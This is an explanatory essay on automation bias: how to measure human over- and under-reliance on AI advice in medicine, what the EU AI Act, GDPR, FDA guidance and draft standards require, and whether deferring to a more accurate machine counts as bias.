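In the best-fitting version of the formula, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, which indicates strong automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist's own evidence puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. A Bayesian would raise the estimate to 71%, but a radiologist with these weights would raise it only to about 35%.

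Giving the AI too little weight can't be the whole explanation, because people who adjust their estimates too little, but in the right direction, still end up better off. The radiologists also seem to have treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition, but it is evidence against it if the radiologist has already seen a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 80%.

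Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the AI's prediction pointed the wrong way in this sense in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing it moved radiologists' estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' diagnosis, while a Bayesian's would have moved 8.5 points closer. In another quarter, where treating the AI as independent led at worst to too small a change in the right direction, the radiologists' estimates moved 9.5 points closer. In the rest, where treating it as independent could make someone overreact, their estimates moved 3.2 points further away. These effects roughly cancel out, so the average shows no benefit.

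Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a hospital would do best to let the AI decide some cases alone and have radiologists decide most of the rest without seeing its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the hospital should show them the prediction in many more cases.

These weights describe the radiologists as a group, and individuals varied widely. About 48% did improve with the AI. The radiologists had only a short introduction to the AI, including 50 example patients, so they might have learned to use it better over months of work.

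The definition of automation bias compares *b* with *d*, so it also includes someone who gives the AI a weight of 0.9 and their own evidence a weight of 0.5, even though they respond to the AI less than a Bayesian would. Such a person might need encouragement to trust their own evidence more, rather than a warning about the AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating related pieces of evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and it can cause over-reliance even in people who weigh each piece correctly. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of an infection, and a blood test result then multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to 50%. A program that uses only the same blood test then issues an alert. The alert adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 50%. But a doctor who treats it as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again and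 reach 80%.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the AI's information. They measure the value of information by how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if used perfectly. Let *v*(*H*) be the value of what the person knows and *v*(*H*, *A*) the value of that knowledge together with the AI's signal. The AI then adds

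*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*H*, *A*) − *v*(*H*).

People don't use information perfectly, so they lose some of this value. Amin and colleagues call this loss a behavioural penalty. The AI makes people's decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than *v*(*A* | *H*).

The result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, people benefit from the AI even if they ignore the overlap. If it is moderate, people count the shared evidence twice, so the AI does harm until it is good enough to help. If it is large, showing people the AI's advice is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over completely. These results come from a theoretical model, but they fit the radiology experiment, where the AI and the radiologists drew much of their information from the same image.

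Ignoring how common something is can also lead to over-reliance. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that people often judge an AI's suggestion by how reliable the system is and forget the base rate, meaning how likely the conclusion was to begin with. The correct probability that a flagged patient has a disease is

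(recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where recall is the share of diseased patients that the AI flags. If the AI flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and 2% of patients have it, a flagged patient has about a 16% chance of being ill. A doctor who takes the AI's 90% recall as the answer relies on it far too much.

Mikhaylova and colleagues value this approach because it lets researchers look for errors in reasoning even when nobody can check the outcome, such as when an employer predicts how a job candidate will perform. Researchers still need the base rate and the AI's error rates, which have to come from cases where somebody did check the outcome. What the AI reports also matters. A well-calibrated probability of disease already takes the base rate into account, so a doctor who adjusts it for the base rate counts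 the same evidence twice.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

Researchers can easily overestimate how well a rational decision-maker would do. To calculate the benchmark *R*, they need to know how often the AI beats the person in similar cases, but a hotel review or a defendant's file contains so much detail that no two cases are alike. If researchers use all of it, their imaginary decision-maker in effect memorises the answers and picks the right one whenever either the person or the AI has it. This overfitting reintroduces hindsight scoring, because nobody could have known those answers in advance.

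Guo and colleagues respond by calculating an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. The overfitted version is the upper bound. For the lower bound, they use an algorithm to sort similar cases into groups and find which answer does better in each group. A rational decision-maker could do at least this well by ignoring differences within groups. Very small groups would allow memorising again, so they test each grouping on data they had set aside and choose one that scores well without doing much worse on that data.

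The true benchmark should lie between these bounds. Their main analysis of the three experiments uses the upper bound, but they report that the conclusions also hold with the lower one. This check matters most for the law school questions, where some of the discrimination loss measured with the upper bound might consist of errors nobody could have predicted. Discrimination was still the main source of loss on those questions with the lower bound.

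A harder problem is that the rational decision-maker knows how often the AI is wrong and in which kinds of cases, while a doctor using a new program does not. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied what people do in this position. ("DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI produces its recommendations.) They showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. About half had information about how the AI was trained and how often it was right.

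Kovach and colleagues point out that without such information, there is no single Bayesian answer to compare people with. Someone who believes the AI is right 95% of the time should revise a lot, and someone who believes it is right 55% of the time should hardly revise at all. Both can be rational, so researchers can't call either biased without assuming what they should have believed about the AI.

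But a fixed belief about the AI's accuracy doesn't explain the 60,252 revisions in the experiment very well. Suppose someone thinks that an "over 21" recommendation triples the odds. They should raise an estimate of 50% to 75%, but an estimate of 5% only to about 14%. Participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted an estimate close to 0 or 100%. People who knew the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern, so lack of information can't fully explain it.

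Rules that don't follow Bayes' theorem fitted these revisions better than a version of the formula that Agarwal and colleagues used. Under one such rule, people move a fixed share of the way towards a belief that agrees with the recommendation. This doesn't refute the radiology results, since the radiologists saw probabilities instead of bare verdicts, but it suggests that weights like *b* and *d* may not carry over from one kind of advice to another.

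One solution is to compare people with a rational learner who starts with the same information and sees the same feedback. A doctor in their first week with a program would then face a lower standard than one in their second year. Researchers would still have to choose the learner's starting beliefs, and a doctor who had good reason to distrust the hospital's previous program might reasonably start with different beliefs.

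The benchmark may also depend on cues that no person could use. To estimate what a Bayesian would conclude, Agarwal and colleagues fed a machine-learning model the AI's predictions and the radiologist's estimates for many conditions at once. The radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient and couldn't have done that calculation in their heads. Such a benchmark is still useful for estimating how much a better design could help, but it is a poor basis for blaming anyone, and it leaves out the time and effort needed to use every cue.

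A doctor who can't tell when a generally better program is wrong does best to follow it every time. A rational decision-maker who could spot some of its errors would follow it less, so Guo and colleagues' formulas classify the doctor as over-relying and count the entire shortfall as reliance loss. But if the doctor cut back to the "appropriate" level of reliance by rejecting suggestions at random, the doctor's score would fall. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

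A less demanding benchmark would avoid some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a simple statistical formula that combines a radiologist's own estimate with the AI's. The formula would rank a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. A hospital could run this formula on its own computers, so real radiologists could meet this standard with a little help, unlike the standard set by the ideal Bayesian.

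## What laws and official guidance specify

Each of the four standards could give a hospital a different answer about whether its doctors rely too much on the prescribing program. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies to address it, but does not choose among the standards. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Act mentions no other cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this one.

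### The duty in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The duty covers only "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, recruitment, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14(4)(b), as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

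The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

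Article 14(4)(b) doesn't set a maximum error rate, prescribe a way to measure reliance, or specify the comparison that makes reliance excessive. A provider could argue that overseers make fewer mistakes with its system than without it, while a critic could point to every wrong answer they accepted from it. The text gives no basis for preferring either argument.

The phrase "automatically relying or over-relying" also combines two different ideas. Only over-relying presupposes a reference standard. Automatically relying describes how a person decides, much as Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition does. A doctor who accepts the program's choice between tablets and capsules without looking relies on it automatically, even if checking would take more time than preventing the errors is worth. The Act therefore labels some behaviour automation bias even though it is optimal under the checking rule,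 but it only requires overseers to be aware of the tendency.

Other parts of Article 14 narrow the gap slightly. Human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the risks and the context. This resembles the idea that the best amount of checking depends on the harm from a missed error. Only the paragraph on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, sets a number. It requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where other laws may treat it as disproportionate.

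Having two people check may add less protection than lawmakers expect. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Those pairs worked together, however, and separate checks might work better if neither person knows the other's conclusion.

Article 14 does not address under-reliance. It requires providers to enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output, but not to help them recognise when they should accept one. A doctor who is aware of automation bias could still harm patients by rejecting every suggestion a program makes, including the correct ones.

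A provider can also avoid the duty under Article 6(3) by deciding for itself that a system used in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, in which case Article 14 doesn't apply. One ground is that the system is "not meant to replace or influence" an assessment that a person has already completed, without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system anyway. The two-step experiments support this objection, since participants who had completed their own assessment still sometimes gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider Article 14(4)(b) before they claim this exception.

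### Providers have the duty and deployers control many of the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for putting the duty on providers, who they argue are the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones. Providers control the system's design, interface and instructions. But psychologists have also linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, time pressure and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls many of these.

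Suppose the provider of the prescribing program moves the allergy record next to the drug's name and adds a clear warning about automation bias. The hospital then raises each doctor's load from 20 patients a day to 30, and the doctors stop reading both the record and the warning. The provider has done what Article 14(4)(b) seems to require, but the bias still appears in a workplace the provider doesn't run.

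Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible rather than certain.

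They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice. The experiments suggest a notice would achieve little. The flight-simulator students whose training explained the errors and how to avoid them still followed 43% of the aid's wrong directives.

For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely. Some of the best measures may not raise anyone's awareness. For example, doctors might catch more bad suggestions if the hospital gave each of them fewer patients, even if they had never heard of automation bias. If the duty covered only awareness, this change would not count towards meeting it, so the duty would give the hospital no reason to make the change.

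### Proving that someone was biased

Awareness is a state of mind, which makes the duty hard to enforce. Courts do establish states of mind in other cases, such as intent in criminal law. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that offering the information is not enough if overseers do not take it in, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

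However, awareness of the danger is only loosely linked to behaviour. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a single false warning knew that such a warning was not enough to justify a shutdown. A court would have been wrong to infer from their behaviour that nobody had made them aware of the danger.

Proving that bias occurred is a problem in itself. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that legal cases usually concern one decision or a few, while it normally takes many to show a bias. In the introduction's example, it took each doctor's full record to show that Doctor A leaned towards the program and Doctor B didn't. A patient who sued over one wrong prescription would have one data point. (For decisions such as whom to interview for a job, there may not even be an agreed correct answer.)

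An investigator could re-enact the work as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. Standardised tests of susceptibility to automation bias might become available. They are cautious about these too, because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

That leaves expert testimony, which they consider the most likely form of proof. A psychologist could review people's working conditions, the information they had about automation bias and the time stamps on their decisions. In cases involving uncertain science, the EU's Court of Justice has considered experts' credentials and whether they work for public or private institutions, so testimony from a provider's own psychologist might carry less weight than testimony from an independent one.

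Time stamps could be useful, since the students in the life-support experiment who caught the wrong diagnosis were the ones who had slowed down. If a doctor spent the usual eight seconds on a case with an obvious contradiction, that would be some evidence of inattention. A general pattern of eight-second decisions would be much weaker evidence, because quick acceptance may be the best policy for routine prescriptions.

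Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends, in a non-binding guide to human oversight, that systems record both the action they proposed and the action the person finally took (AESIA, 2025). These records would show how often doctors agree with the program, but not what they would have prescribed without it.

### Tolerating human error on purpose

The Act may leave out under-reliance deliberately. Laux and Ruschemeier offer a reading in which the law accepts human error as long as it doesn't shift the power to decide from people to machines. On this reading, a doctor who wrongly overrules the program makes a mistake that comes with human autonomy, while one who wrongly defers to it lets the program make the decision. Both mistakes may harm the patient equally, but only wrongly deferring defeats the purpose of having a human overseer.

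This reading amounts to giving the two errors different weights. Suppose that when a doctor and the program disagree, one of them is right, and the chance that it is the program is *p*. If accepting a wrong suggestion counts *k* times as heavily as rejecting a right one, the doctor should accept only when

*p* > *k*(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, the doctor should follow the program whenever it is more likely than not to be right. With *k* = 4, the doctor should follow it only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose the program is right in 75 of 100 disagreements and the doctor can't tell which ones. Under the second rule, the doctor would reject every suggestion and make 75 mistakes instead of 25. The law would have preserved human control but led to 50 more wrong prescriptions.

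That may be acceptable when a court sentences a defendant, where many people think a human should decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. It is harder to defend for prescriptions. Article 14 also states that oversight exists to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a wrongly rejected suggestion can endanger all three. Laux and Ruschemeier present this reading as a way to make sense of the text and don't claim that lawmakers intended it. Another explanation they give for the weak wording is that scientists don't yet know enough about the causes and remedies of automation bias.

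Whatever lawmakers intended, the text may lead providers to encourage people to reject outputs too often. A provider could protect itself by displaying doubts about every output, but the resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people whom the decisions affect. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied already gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own evidence, so a general warning against over-reliance would have made this problem worse.

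### Whether the output was decisive

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also limits how far organisations can rely on automated systems, but it has no concept of over-reliance. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. It is hard to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated.

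*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to take part in the decision process, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Someone who approves every output without checking it takes part in the process but does not oversee the system. A supervisor who sees only a few cases may still oversee the system well if they monitor it closely and can stop it, even though they take no part in most decisions.

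The Court of Justice made the GDPR's test more demanding in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. An employee of the lender makes the final decision and can depart from the score. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, Article 22 still applies if the loan decision was decisively based on the score, and the court looked at the whole process to determine whether it was.

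The SCHUFA test differs from every standard of over-reliance because it concerns only the output's influence on the decision. In the formula for a person's average deviation, *r* records whether they adopted the aid's answer and *s* records whether they should have. The test requires something like *r* but not *s*. The closest research measure is the reliance level, which excludes cases where the lender's employee would have reached the same decision alone.

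Suppose a lender's employees follow the score in 98 of 100 disagreements, and the score is right in all 98 and wrong in the other two. Their reliance is perfect when judged against the correct answers, even though the score was clearly decisive. A doctor, by contrast, might overrule the prescribing program in most disagreements but accept a few suggestions that the open chart contradicts. The doctor over-relies on the program in those few cases, even though it is rarely decisive.

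Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The lender's decisions would still count as automated if the score determined who gets a loan, even if its employees were made aware of automation bias.

### Definitions outside EU law

In the United States, concern about over-reliance affects whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't "rely primarily" on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support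 Software* (2026).

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and moved its treatment of automation bias. The 2022 version discussed automation bias under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the revision removed this discussion. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA will now consider, under the fourth criterion, how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that the FDA links automation bias particularly to time-sensitive situations, in which clinicians have less opportunity to review a recommendation.

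The FDA's standard of comparison is therefore a doctor who examines the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it. This is closest to the standard based on the best amount of checking, except that the guidance doesn't weigh the time and effort of the review against its benefit. The criterion also applies to the software's intended purpose, not to what any doctor does.

One of the FDA's examples, in the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is very close to the hospital's prescribing program. The software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules. A program could thus avoid those rules because it displays its reasons, even if some doctors never read them.

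ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines automation bias as people's propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems and ignore contradictory information from other sources, even when that information is correct. This definition is more specific than the AI Act's because it identifies what people neglect. It fits commission errors well but omission errors badly, since a pilot who misses a fault because no alarm sounded has not favoured any suggestion. Under the "even when" wording, someone who ignores contradictory information shows the bias whether or not that information is correct.

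The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large group of experts, describes automation bias as trusting AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny. This description also sets a standard for checking, but it doesn't specify how much scrutiny is sufficient.

UK law is closer to the SCHUFA ruling. Since Parliament amended it in 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In earlier guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh a recommendation actively and to have the authority and competence to reject it. It also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output. The second condition is essential because even a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time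 with a program that is right 99% of the time.

The 2024 generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes automation bias as excessive deference to automated systems, but doesn't define "excessive". Unlike Article 14, the profile also covers the opposite error, stating that experts may be needlessly averse to generative AI and so deprive themselves and others of its benefits.

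| Document | Compared with what | Evidence that would count | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Not specified | Not specified | Provider, then regulators and courts |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | No comparison; the test is whether the output was decisive | The output's role in the whole process | Data protection authorities and courts |
| FDA guidance | A professional who independently reviews the basis for a recommendation | The software's purpose and the information it shows, with urgency and level of automation | Manufacturer and the FDA |
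| ISO/IEC definition | A person who takes account of contradictory information | Not specified | Not specified |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Sufficient scrutiny | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK law and guidance | Meaningful involvement by a person | Signs of active review, with authority to reject the output | The organisation, then the regulator |
| NIST profile | Not specified | Not specified | Organisations that choose to use it |

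### A European standard in draft

European standards bodies are still writing harmonised standards that may fill some of the gaps in the AI Act. These standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) instructed the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to cover every element of Article 14. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The deadline was 31 August 2025, but the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared almost a year later. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's page for the draft,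 lists a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public comment deadline of 7 October.

The draft goes further than the Act in at least one respect. DIN's published table of contents lists a clause on "Automation bias and human factors", with one part on awareness and another on testing for automation bias. Other clauses cover overload and the measures that deployers carry out, which are among the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier thought the Act had neglected. But the two parts on automation bias share one page with the beginning of the next clause, so they can't describe a test in much detail.

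Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people interact with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with new findings on all the relevant biases, including people's tendency to distrust algorithms. The Commission is more conservative. It instructs the standards bodies to reflect the "state of the art", which means accepted good practice and doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research.

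Neither phrase would settle what to compare people with, because researchers disagree about it. A provider told to follow the state of research could choose the comparison that made its system look best and cite respectable papers in support. The harmonised standard would therefore have to specify the comparison.

It would also have to specify how much testing to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for employers, with questions such as whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions are sensible, but an employer could answer yes to all of them without knowing whether its recruiters ever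 reject a bad recommendation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires people to be *able* to override a system, which a regulator has little means of verifying.

AESIA proposes a more direct test, in which the provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer would use it before launch and during training, but never on real cases. In one example, the system proposes the wrong dose of insulin, and the doctor must notice and correct it. The test resembles the experiments with planted errors. It may also reduce automation bias, since students in the life-support experiment who had already seen the aid fail rarely accepted a later wrong diagnosis.

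The guide doesn't set a pass mark or suggest comparing the results with those of people working unaided. It also concentrates on the planted errors, which would reward people for rejecting every suggestion. Suppose a test contains 15 right suggestions and five wrong ones. One doctor accepts 14 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Another rejects all 20. The second doctor scores better on the planted errors, with five out of five against the first doctor's four, but hasn't distinguished good suggestions from bad. Subtracting the share of wrong suggestions accepted from the share of right ones accepted gives 14/15 − 1/5 = 0.73 for the first doctor and 0 for the second.

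A test would probably also overstate doctors' vigilance, because those who know that some suggestions are deliberately wrong have a reason to check more than usual. The hospital could reduce this effect by mixing occasional test cases into long training sessions, though it would need many cases to get a reliable error rate for each doctor.

How a tester reports results can matter as much as the test. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of errors, so it can rise when an aid improves. If a program cut a hospital's errors from 20 to four per 100 patients, and two of those four came from accepting bad advice, automation bias would account for half of the remaining errors.

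The choice of denominator leaves even more discretion. Unless the harmonised standard fixes it, a provider and an injured patient's expert could count the same doctor's errors correctly and report different rates. The provider could divide the errors by all patients and report 4% to a regulator, while the expert could divide them by the cases where the doctor was initially right and the system wrong, and report 40% to a court.

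## Whether following a more accurate machine can be bias

A critic can call it bias when a doctor follows a program that is right more often than the doctor is, even if everyone agrees on the correct answers and the denominators. Yet following such a program seems sensible. Scoring one invented record by each of the four standards shows where the disagreement comes from.

### One record, opposite verdicts

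Suppose a doctor judges whether a drug is safe for each of 1,000 patients, then sees the prescribing program's verdict, and then gives a final answer. The doctor's first answers and the program's verdicts compare as follows:

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right at first | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

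There are only two possible answers, so the doctor and the program disagree about 180 + 80 = 260 patients. The doctor switches to the program's answer for 200 of them, and the program is right about 150 of those and wrong about 50. If the doctor keeps every answer that the program confirms, the final score is 720 + 150 + 30 = 900.

The doctor gets 100 more answers right with the program than alone, which is a large improvement. But on the 100 patients where the program errs, the doctor's correct answers fall from 80 to 30.

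Measured against the correct answer, the doctor over-relies on the program. The program disagreed with 80 of the doctor's correct answers, and the doctor gave up 50 of them, or 62.5%. The doctor also rejected 30 correct suggestions, so the average deviation over the 260 disagreements is (50 − 30)/260, or about +0.08, a slight lean towards the program.

The record can't show whether the doctor checked enough, because it doesn't include what the doctor looked at or how much time or effort a check would have taken.

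Under the rational benchmark, the doctor under-relied on the program, which is the opposite of the result under the correct-answer standard. The program is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. If nothing distinguishes those cases from the other 80, the best policy is to follow the program every time, but the doctor followed it in only 200, a reliance level of 77%.

| Standard | Result | Verdict |
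| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided performance, all cases | 900 right instead of 800 | The program helps |
| Unaided performance, program's errors only | 30 right instead of 80 | The program harms |
| Correct answer | 50 of 80 correct answers given up | Over-reliance |
| Best amount of checking | Not in the record | None |
| Rational choice, no cue | 77% reliance, when 100% is best | Under-reliance |

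The last verdict has a weakness. A doctor who followed the program in a random 200 of the 260 disagreements would average

720 + 180 × (200/260) + 80 × (60/260) ≈ 877

right answers. This doctor got 900, and luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such records. The doctor had probably noticed something that helped to tell the program's good suggestions from its bad ones. In that case, it was wrong to assume that there was no cue.

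### The same decisions with a visible cue

Now suppose that in 100 of the 260 disagreements, a note on the screen warns that the patient takes a medicine missing from the program's database. The doctor is right in 60 of these cases and the program in 40. In the 160 disagreements without a note, the doctor is right in 20 and the program in 140.

A rational decision-maker would keep the doctor's answer whenever the note appears and follow the program otherwise. That gives 720 + 60 + 140 = 920 right answers, with a reliance level of 160/260, or 62%. The doctor's reliance level of 77% now counts as over-reliance, although the recorded decisions have not changed.

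The formulas from Guo and colleagues split the doctor's shortfall into two parts. Someone who had to follow the program 200 times would do best to follow it in all 160 cases without a note and in 40 of the 100 with one. They would average 720 + 140 + 16 + 36 = 912 right answers, which is the mis-reliant benchmark. The doctor gets 900 right, 20 fewer than the best possible 920. Of those 20 answers, 8 (40%) are lost by following the program too often and 12 (60%) by following it in the wrong cases.

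Even this breakdown hides two opposite mistakes. If the doctor chose at random within each group, the totals imply that the doctor followed the program in about 53 of the 100 cases with a note and 147 of the 160 without one. Such a doctor noticed the note but only partly used it. The doctor lost about 10 right answers by following the program in cases with a note, and nearly as many by overruling it in the others. A general warning to trust the program less might correct the first mistake, but it would probably make the second one worse.

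A colleague who follows the program in all 260 disagreements also gets 900 answers right. This is the best possible use of the program unless there is a note, in which case the colleague has over-relied and the whole shortfall of 20 comes from following the program too often. So by the rational standard, following a more accurate machine can be bias only when the person could have known when not to follow it.

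A small change in the doctor's accuracy can also switch the label from under-reliance to over-reliance. Suppose the doctor were right in 49 of the 100 cases with a note instead of 60, and the totals stayed the same. The best policy would again be to follow the program every time, so a reliance level of 77% would be under-reliance. If the doctor were right in 51 of them, the best reliance level would be 62%, and the doctor would be over-relying. The best possible score would differ by only two answers in 1,000 between these two cases. A researcher who reports only "over-reliance" or "under-reliance" may therefore be reporting a difference too small to matter to a hospital.

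### What counts as available

Whether this doctor was biased therefore depends on whether the note was available. A note on the screen clearly is, but a note in a file that takes twenty minutes to open would not be under the test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, which excludes information that is unreasonably hard to reach. The test also depends on expertise. If only a specialist would realise that the missing medicine mattered, a specialist and a junior doctor could make identical decisions and only the specialist would be biased.

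Jovchevski and colleagues apply this test to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target before approving it. Other writers have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues call it wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable time to verify the targets or act on what they found. On their account, an organisation that makes checking impossible doesn't make its staff biased, even if their decisions turn out badly.

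Similarly, if the hospital moved the note to a file that nobody had time to open, the best attainable score would fall from 920 to 900. The measure would no longer show any over-reliance by the doctor, but only because the hospital had made good decisions harder.

Researchers also can't see some of what a person knows. The doctor may have felt certain about some of the 80 disputed answers and nearly guessed the others. An answer of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't record how certain the doctor was, so a benchmark calculated from such answers may leave out the best cue the doctor had. Asking for a probability would capture part of it, though people often misjudge how certain they should be.

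### Deference as a wrong in itself

So far accuracy has been the only standard, and the dispute has been over how to measure it. Jovchevski and colleagues think this leaves out what is most troubling about strong automation bias, in which a person sees contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway. They call this epistemic deference, since the person gives the machine's judgment more credit simply because it comes from the machine. They argue that such deference interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

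They accept that it can be rational to defer to a system that reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task, if people can't verify its output or would need an unreasonably long time to do so. They add that human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases. They object to deference when people have evidence from which they judged, or could have judged, that the output was wrong.

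They give several arguments that this deference undermines autonomy, one of which concerns consistency. A system classifies a lung nodule as benign, but the radiologist sees that it has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily. The radiologist knows both are warning signs and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, yet discharges the patient because the system seems more authoritative. The radiologist has acted against their own judgment, so the action is not fully self-governed.

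Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this covers only people who are fairly sure of their own view. A less certain radiologist could take the system's answer as evidence, change their mind and discharge the patient without being inconsistent.

They judge uncertain people by their capacity to revise beliefs. Someone who keeps seeing evidence that a system is wrong should come to trust it less. A single error needn't change anyone's mind about a system that is usually right, but they argue that continued deference beyond some threshold suggests the person has stopped responding to evidence.

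They don't say where the threshold lies, and repeated errors alone would not reach it in the invented record. A doctor who kept count would find that the program was right in 180 disagreements and wrong in 80. That doctor should expect more errors but, without a cue, should still follow the program. The argument works better when the errors form a recognisable pattern, such as the cases with the note. Someone who never learned that pattern, even after hundreds of examples, would seem not to be revising their beliefs.

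The last argument about autonomy is that people act autonomously only if they regard themselves as a legitimate authority on the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues think organisations can weaken this attitude. If doctors have to write a long justification every time they depart from the program, but none when they agree with it, disagreement becomes an exception they must defend. Doctors who rarely exercise their own judgment may also lose confidence in it. On this view, strong automation bias is a symptom of how the organisation distributes authority, as well as a failure of the individual.

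### The duty to give reasons

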